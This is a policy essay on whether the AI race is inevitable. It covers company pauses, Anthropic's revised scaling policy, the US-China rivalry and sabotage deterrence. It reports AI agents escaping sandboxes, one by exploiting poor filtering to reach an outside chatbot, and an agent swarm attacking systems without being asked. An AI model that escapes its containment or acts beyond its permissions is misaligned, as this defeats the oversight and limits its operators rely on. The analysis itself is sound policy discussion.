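| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
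| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

The last row is what people usually mean by a race. Anthropic's promises resemble sensible play in a stag hunt, and the first fits the Frontrunner's pause in Roussel and colleagues' model. But conditional promises don't stop a race that has already started, because every developer can wait for another to stop first.

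The policy is also weakest for what may be the most dangerous AI, systems that could compress two years of progress into one. An intelligence explosion might begin at roughly this point. Anthropic says it expects to lead the industry in precautions for such systems but can't guarantee safety on its own.

Supporters of the change can point out that the new policy also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models and to let outside experts review some of those reports. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. But it was always free to pause, and people valued the old promise because it limited the company's discretion over whether to do so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments and that some now consider such commitments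 worthless.

Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any such pause had happened, because it expected competition to make keeping it a disadvantage. This is strong evidence that rivalry changes what companies are willing to promise. It does not show how much rivalry changes what they do, because a company may do more than it promises.

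### Models held back and training paused

Companies have withheld models many times, usually for months. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of launching it. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made chatbots famous, and explained that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. By Anthropic's account, concern about speeding up the field led it first to wait and then, once rivals had moved, to release.

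In 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Axios described the August pause more narrowly, as two weeks without some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, describes how an agent assigned to look up information exploited poor filtering of internet address requests to reach a public chatbot outside its sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models but kept ChatGPT and its paid service for developers running as usual. It abandoned the affected training run and planned to start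 a new one with more measures against such behaviour. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

A few days later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's tendency to act without permission. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, without live internet access. By the end of November it had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public.

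These pauses show that a company under competitive pressure can stop, which refutes the strongest version of the claim about self-interest. They fall far short of refuting the weaker version. Both followed incidents that OpenAI had to explain to governments and customers, so continuing would have had disadvantages too. Together they lasted less than four weeks. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September. A company may find it easier to pause a training run when it needs the chips to serve customers.

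Anthropic also slowed some of its work around the same time as OpenAI. It had found three sandbox escapes of its own after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. According to 北京商报, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and stopped nonessential training. A company loses less ground by pausing when a competitor has similar trouble at the same time.

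### The employees' letter and Amodei's two essays

In July 2026, before either of OpenAI's pauses, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* says that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow the acceleration of AI development unilaterally. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

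The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel competitive pressure, since its signatories had little reason to invent it. It is also evidence that they don't consider the outcome inevitable, since they asked for tools to control it. But they did not ask their own employers to stop. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

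Amodei took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons he had become more worried. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including the company Hugging Face's. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

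Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits on the pace of progress that companies in democracies would agree on with government help, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, so by his own account most of the plan depends on rivals slowing down too. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training, and he presented coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

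The second essay, of 30 November, contains firmer commitments. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wants a law that would slow the loop in which AI improves AI by making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own as an experiment.

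Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time each measure would gain. His group, the AI Futures Project, used its own forecasting model, whose median results were these:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
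| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model makes this figure slightly too low. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The estimates have wide uncertainty, and the group favours a much longer halt. But if they are even roughly right, Anthropic would also lose less of its lead than Amodei suggests, because it would reach the same capabilities only a few days later.

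Outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's pause in pretraining would have happened anyway. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished a round of training and was using its computers for the next stage. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

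The same discussion contains a defence of Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think a good outcome is 80% likely if Anthropic builds the technology quickly, but only 60% likely if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. If we also assume that a slow, coordinated effort would succeed 95% of the time, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of it persuading everyone else to slow down is above (80 − 60)/(95 − 60), or about 57%. Few people would think a unilateral halt that persuasive. But the argument depends on the leaders' confidence that they are 20 points safer than their rivals. If every company believes this about itself, they will all keep going, even though most will be wrong about how much safer they are.

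### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

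That sentence is striking because OpenAI's founders had thought someone would build superhuman AI regardless. If every frontier developer accepted the same position and could verify that the others did too, the result would come close to the mutual restraint in the stag hunt. For now it is a statement of preference, and OpenAI has not said at what level of capability it would stop if its rivals refused to.

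Companies that share a limit also have to agree on how to measure it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. It is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each word fragment that actually comes next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could meet such a limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model more dangerous. Even so, it is unusual for two such close rivals to discuss in public how they might measure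 a limit on both of them.

### Sceptical readings

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. Large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, and a speed limit would protect whoever was ahead when it took effect. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a related point from the opposite political direction. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he observes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself.

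The details of the plan count somewhat against the charge of capture. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the rules. An industry trying to escape regulation would normally oppose both. The waiting period would apply only to models that significantly advance capabilities, so it would mainly restrict the leaders. A leader still has more reason than its rivals to want a slower race, though its self-interest wouldn't make a slower race any less safe.

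In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026), who has long worked on AGI himself, accepts that much of what Amodei and his colleagues say is reasonable, but thinks their worry is "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". He doesn't accuse them of lying, but argues that people in complex societies tell themselves stories that make their conflicting motives seem more consistent than they are, and that the struggle over limited resources pushes companies and countries towards grandiosity and self-protection. On this view, even sincere leaders can propose a slowdown whose conditions nobody is likely to meet.

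Goertzel's account fits the history of promises that companies made early and dropped when keeping them meant giving something up. It fits less well with the abandoned training run and the withheld model, which were sacrifices OpenAI had already made. The account is also hard to test, because an advocate can explain a sincere sacrifice as a subtler kind of self-interest. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

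### Announcements, actions and costs

| Measure | Announcement | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a rival | 2018 | No known use, and absent from the 2026 principles |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, whatever rivals do | 2023 | Gone since February 2026 |
| OpenAI's first pause | August 2026 | Complete, after about two weeks |
| OpenAI's second pause | September 2026 | Complete, after 11 days |
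| Evaluators inside Anthropic | September 2026 | In place since October |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | November 2026 | Under way |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | November 2026 | An experiment without results so far |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | November 2026 | A proposal |
| Shared limits on superintelligence | November 2026 | A proposal |

The measures AI companies have completed were brief or did little to slow AI development. Measures that might slow it a great deal are still proposals and depend on rivals or governments.

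A company can also hold back a release without holding back development. Axios reported on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

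If the companies keep such models to themselves, the public is safer from misuse, but the models can still help to build their successors, so a company could keep racing even if it released nothing for a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes pacing harder.

No company has yet permanently lost its position by slowing down alone. Anthropic probably came closest in 2022, when it held back Claude and OpenAI took the consumer market. But by September 2026 Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race, and Google, which was also late with a chatbot, is again among the leading developers. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the latest delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors view delays.

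These cases count against the premise that an institution that declines to take a step will lose out to those that take it. Anthropic and Google each gave up a chance to be first and survived. But both recovered by rejoining the race, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that stayed out. Such a company would also be easy to overlook, because people judge the industry by its leaders, and a developer that stopped for good would no longer be one.

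## Whether the United States and China are in a race

Even if every American AI company agreed to slow down, Chinese companies might carry on. This is probably the hardest version of the inevitability claim to answer, because a government can make all the companies in its own country stop, but nobody can make both the United States and China stop. The claim that neither country can stop because the other won't assumes that each is racing and would keep racing whatever the other did. What the two countries say, build and fund is evidence for or against that assumption.

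### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for racing in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whichever country leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated researchers could produce a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. He compares this with the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them.

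He expects China to compete hard once its leaders understand this. In the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could build larger data centres. It could also steal the algorithms, because security at American companies was poor.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country could gain so much by cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, so neither could have won a war by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead on AGI is decisive, a country that secretly broke a treaty would win. He therefore wants the United States to get about two years ahead and use part of that lead to make its AI safe. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference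 in return for limits on China's own AI.

Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China not to attack while a rival approaches total dominance. Aschenbrenner himself expects a "tremendous" incentive to strike first.

The two-year lead has not appeared either. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap may be wider. But Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of two months would leave "no margin at all for safety". If the gap is close to that small, a race would bring the dangers he describes without the time to deal with them. He could answer that the United States should therefore tighten security and widen its lead, but China would notice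 the attempt.

His argument, the most influential case for racing, is also a forecast. He wrote about what China would do "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI, and did not claim that China was racing in 2024.

### What Washington means by winning

American officials talk about AI as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the slogan "Winning the Race", which proposed removing regulations, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government. The *New York Times* of 14 September 2026, which Rendall and colleagues cite, quoted President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

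It is less clear what they want to win. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that AGI is imminent a distraction. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes this economic aim, which is more like securing oil, from a military one, which is more like building nuclear weapons. A contest for market share has no finish, so it isn't a race in the sense that matters here. It can still push companies to build more capable AI, but a country can recover from losing some of the market for a year.

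Export policy fits the economic aim better. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the administration announced its plan to win the race around the time it let Nvidia resume selling certain AI chips to China. In December 2025, the administration also allowed sales of the more powerful H200 chip under some conditions. A government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its only serious rival the chips to build it. Sacks replies that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

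The policy has since become stricter in one respect. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed an American licence to put advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). American policy has therefore been inconsistent, as one would expect from a government whose officials disagree about whether superintelligence is coming.

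### What Chinese leaders and companies say and fund

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from April 2025, is a staged debate between a believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a sceptic who doesn't. The believer supports this view with statements from Chinese technology executives. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI", and the founder of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that AGI was his company's ultimate goal. He argued that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025, Wu also set out a path from AGI to superintelligence.

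The sceptic relies mostly on money and computing power:

| Chinese commitment | Size | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's spending on cloud and AI hardware, over three years | About $17.5 billion a year | Google alone spent $52.6 billion in 2024 |
| Bank of China's support for the whole AI industry, over five years | About $28 billion a year | The Stargate data-centre project planned $100 billion a year |
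| Data centres in an industry ministry funding round for general AI | 1,024 AI chips each | Clusters of 100,000 chips |

China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but spread them over many small ones. ChinaTalk judges that the sceptic has the better case, especially about the government, but warns that this could change.

When the Politburo first called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023, the phrase could mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI, and an article in the *People's Daily* soon gave it the second, more modest meaning. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China uses the phrase again but promises only to "explore" paths to it, which Transformer reads as a lack of commitment. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan lists it separately from general-purpose models,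 so the modest reading no longer fits. She also notes that a professor who expects AI to improve itself by acting in the world briefed the Politburo in April 2025, at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. She concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced that it is close.

Many Chinese scientists also expect a different route to AGI. They think a machine has to learn from the physical world through robots, rather than by writing better versions of its own code. This route would take longer, and it suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also finds Chinese researchers looking for other routes, but describes general AI as "a key strategic goal" of research in both countries. Doubts about the American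 method therefore don't show a lack of interest in building AGI.

Qian's strongest evidence against the sceptics is that Chinese laboratories are automating AI research without mentioning AGI. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Anthropic reported a similar share for May. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported an AI system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed its experience back into its own training. Neither Chinese organisation described its work as a step towards an intelligence explosion. Chinese companies, like American ones, automate their research because doing so is useful, so searching official speeches for "AGI" could miss the most important work.

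Spending is harder to hide than intentions, but it can also mislead. If Chinese companies are only a few months behind American ones while spending a fraction as much, the funding gap makes them look less serious than they are. Public documents show no visible Chinese state project to gather chips and researchers in one place, though they can't rule out a secret programme. The United States has no visible project of this kind either, since private companies own its largest data centres.

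The evidence for commercial competition between companies in both countries is therefore stronger than the evidence for a race between the two states. Commercial competition could be enough to produce superhuman AI, so this doesn't refute the inevitability claim, but it does make a halt look more feasible. If the Chinese government mainly wants AI to run factories and make up for a shrinking workforce, it would give up little by agreeing to ban only superintelligence.

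### Who has promoted the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, concludes in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper he wrote with three co-authors, develops the point by tracing who used the story, and for what, through testimony, advertisements, lobbying and government appointments. The Transformer article is largely based on that paper.

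American alarm about Chinese AI reportedly began in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulating facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times, including to argue for looser copyright rules.

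AI firms and investors have a clear motive to describe a race. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them government support. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

But people with an interest in a claim can still be right about it. The history explains how so many people in Washington could come to believe, without much evidence, that China is racing. It is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but it doesn't establish what China is doing. Transformer also has an interest, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, was formerly called Open Philanthropy and under that name funded two of the research organisations that the article lists as having shaped the Biden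 administration's views on China.

### How belief in a race can start one

A security dilemma arises when one state protects itself in a way that makes another state less safe. The second state then protects itself in turn, which seems to confirm the first one's fears, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted to attack.

A small calculation shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that China is racing to superintelligence. China then builds a huge data centre. It would do this with 90% probability if it were racing, and with 60% probability if it only wanted to sell AI services. The chance that China is racing is now

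(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27.

American confidence that China is holding back has dropped from 80% to 73%. That is below the 75% needed for holding back in the stag hunt described at the start, so a data centre with an innocent purpose would make the United States race. China would see the American response and, in the same way, become less confident that the United States is holding back.

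To solve this problem, each government needs better evidence than a data centre of whether the other is racing. A Chinese promise not to race would hardly help, because a racing government would promise the same thing. Letting foreign inspectors into the data centre would help a great deal, because a racing government would be much less likely to agree to it.

AI makes the problem worse than missiles did. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they could count launchers by satellite, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise. Each side may therefore overestimate its own strength, or enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack has already damaged its systems. Governments that feel they are falling behind might also let AI make nuclear decisions to save time. But Rendall and colleagues note that most leaders still think of superintelligence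 as science fiction, which is a reason to doubt that anyone would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. The same disbelief would keep leaders from taking the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

There are some signs that the spiral has begun. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls provoke Chinese countermeasures, which lead to harsher American controls. It warns that a cornered China could look for leverage over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Transformer reports that the American action plan came out while Chinese and foreign experts were meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it describes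 how the belief would spread. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an online forum post, makes the same criticism of *Situational Awareness*, calling its account of the world "performative" because it helps bring about the danger it describes.

People who want to race can reasonably reply that if China is going to race anyway, American restraint would only waste the lead, and that China's leaders can work out for themselves how valuable superintelligence would be. Qian's account gives the second point some support, since Chinese interest in AGI has grown partly from the ideas of Chinese scientists. American conduct is only one influence on Beijing. But unless its influence is zero, racing makes China more likely to race too, and anyone who recommends racing should count that as a disadvantage.

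Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to control AI, even without a treaty, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Sharing safety research would also show goodwill. But a method that made superhuman AI seem safer could make both governments more willing to build it.

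### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that each country could deter the other by threatening to sabotage its AI project. Unlike the proposals so far, this would not require either country to outrun the other or trust it. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy, and warn that a bid to win the race outright would provoke an attack. Schmidt and Wang had earlier done much to spread the idea of a race. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that warned Congress about Chinese AI in 2021, and in January 2025, two months before the paper appeared, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

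Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence will try to stop the rival from building it. The state can spy on the project, corrupt its software, cut its power and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, and the companies that run them have weak security. If each side knows this, neither should try for sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter AI research that runs without people, since it could quickly produce either a decisive lead or a loss of control.

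Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before:

| Step, if the United States is ahead | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

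Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one analyst's judgement, and modest changes to them would change the result considerably. If each were 80%, the result would be 51%. The second step also requires an actual attack, so the 25% excludes the best outcome, in which China's threat is convincing enough that the United States never races and China never has to attack.

The sharpest criticism comes from three researchers at RAND. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that stops its project loses the project, which is also what it loses if a rival destroys it. So why stop? Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state and that sabotage would work with 80% probability. If sabotage did no other harm, racing would be worth 20 on average and stopping would be worth nothing. The threat deters only if an attack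 does further damage worth more than 25. In general, the further damage *K* has to satisfy

*K* > *V*(1 − *q*)/*q*,

where *V* is the value of success and *q* is the chance that sabotage works. There could easily be such damage. The same data centres serve hospitals and banks, and an attack might lead to war. Stopping could also be worth more than nothing if the rival stopped in return, which Delaney thinks China might well agree to do.

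Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give a different reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that a state that races under threat has to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which slows it down. If it ignores smaller acts of sabotage, it also reveals its intentions, which lets its rivals prepare stronger measures.

Other critics doubt that the threat would work in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development stopped, argues that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. Peter Wildeford and Delaney question whether any country would get far enough ahead to be worth attacking, since the United States and China are only months apart. There is also no single point at which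 a project becomes intolerable, so the leader could enlarge its training runs gradually, without any one step seeming worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without a precise line. For example, no country has tested which cyberattacks on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, even though the exact threshold has never been announced.

They also say it is unfair to blame the plan for the risk of war, because that risk comes from the attempt to build superintelligence. This is only partly convincing. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is dangerous whatever its reason, and a doctrine under which governments prepare for such attacks could make them more likely. The plan also requires each side to leave its projects visible and open to attack. Delaney lists remote data centres and imperfect cybersecurity among the policies that would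 help it work. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the opposite, and a government that locked down its laboratories to protect its lead would appear to its rival to be preparing to escape deterrence.

RAND researchers have proposed less confrontational alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself hard to harm with AI, so that coming second would not be a disaster. This would reduce the fear behind a race, but Frelinger and Mueller are explicit that they are not trying to slow AI down.

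Sabotage matters for the inevitability claim because a state that doesn't trust its rival could use it to prevent the rival from winning, without racing itself. But Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay a dangerous bid for superintelligence "for some years", until verified agreements can take over. In the version of the plan that Delaney describes, the two countries eventually build superintelligence together, slowly. If the plan worked, it could delay superhuman AI and make it safer without stopping it.

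### Words and restraint in 2026

Given the security dilemma, a government's action is evidence of restraint only if a government that was racing would not have done the same.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which the US government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that one analysis considers these measures a licensing system in practice, although the order says it does not create one.

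Washington interfered with a leading company while Chinese models stayed on the market, so it can hold back its own industry despite its fear of China. But the interference lasted 19 days and affected the use of finished models, not the training of new ones. Export controls also keep technology from foreigners, so a government that was racing might well have imposed them too.

In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, Trump dismissed the fear that AI could destroy humanity as a "hoax". His tone softened in October, when he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026). Taken literally, this means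 he would accept limits if China did too. But two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026).

China has been more willing than the United States to talk about international rules. It published a plan for global AI governance in July 2025, within days of the American action plan. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Hine thinks this left the United States to choose between joining the discussion and looking obstructive, and she doubts that the Trump administration will agree to substantial talks. She observes that China promises to benefit all of humanity while using AI to watch and detain Uighurs. China gave up nothing by publishing the plan and embarrassed the United States, so it could have published the plan even if it was racing. In 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*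 reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. Any agreement would require talks, but holding them doesn't commit either government to an agreement.

The wider diplomatic initiatives require even less of the two countries. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside tests "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. A week later the British prime minister,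 Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep people in control of AI. Britain will promote the compact when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

| Step | Who took it | What it has stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models, June | US government | Their use, for 19 days |
| Early government access to new models, June | US government | Part of one OpenAI release |
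| Task force on superintelligence, October | US government | Nothing yet |
| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Nothing |
| UN framework, November | UN secretary-general | Nothing, as it is a proposal |
| Manchester Compact, November | British prime minister | Nothing, as it is a proposal |

Diplomacy often starts with words, and the British and UN proposals were only days old at the beginning of December. But none of these steps included an offer by the United States or China to stop work on superintelligence if the other did the same. The premise that the other side would never stop remains a guess until one of them makes that offer, with inspections that a government intent on racing would refuse.

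## Stopping and undoing the work before superhuman AI exists

If the United States and China did agree to hold back, they could slow the work, so that each advance takes longer, or stop it, so that everyone keeps what they have but nobody advances. Undoing the work would mean that people lost an ability they already had. Parts of AI research can no longer be undone, but governments that want to prevent superhuman AI only need to stop further work, as long as nobody could quickly build it from what already exists.

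In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) rates how hard it would be to reverse developments that could get in the way of a halt. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse inspections, AI companies gain political influence, nobody enforces the rules, developers learn to fool the monitoring of chips |
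| Difficult | AI chips spread to places nobody tracks, more countries make them, developers learn to train one model across many small clusters, society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible | Researchers find more efficient methods, a company trains or releases a dangerous model |

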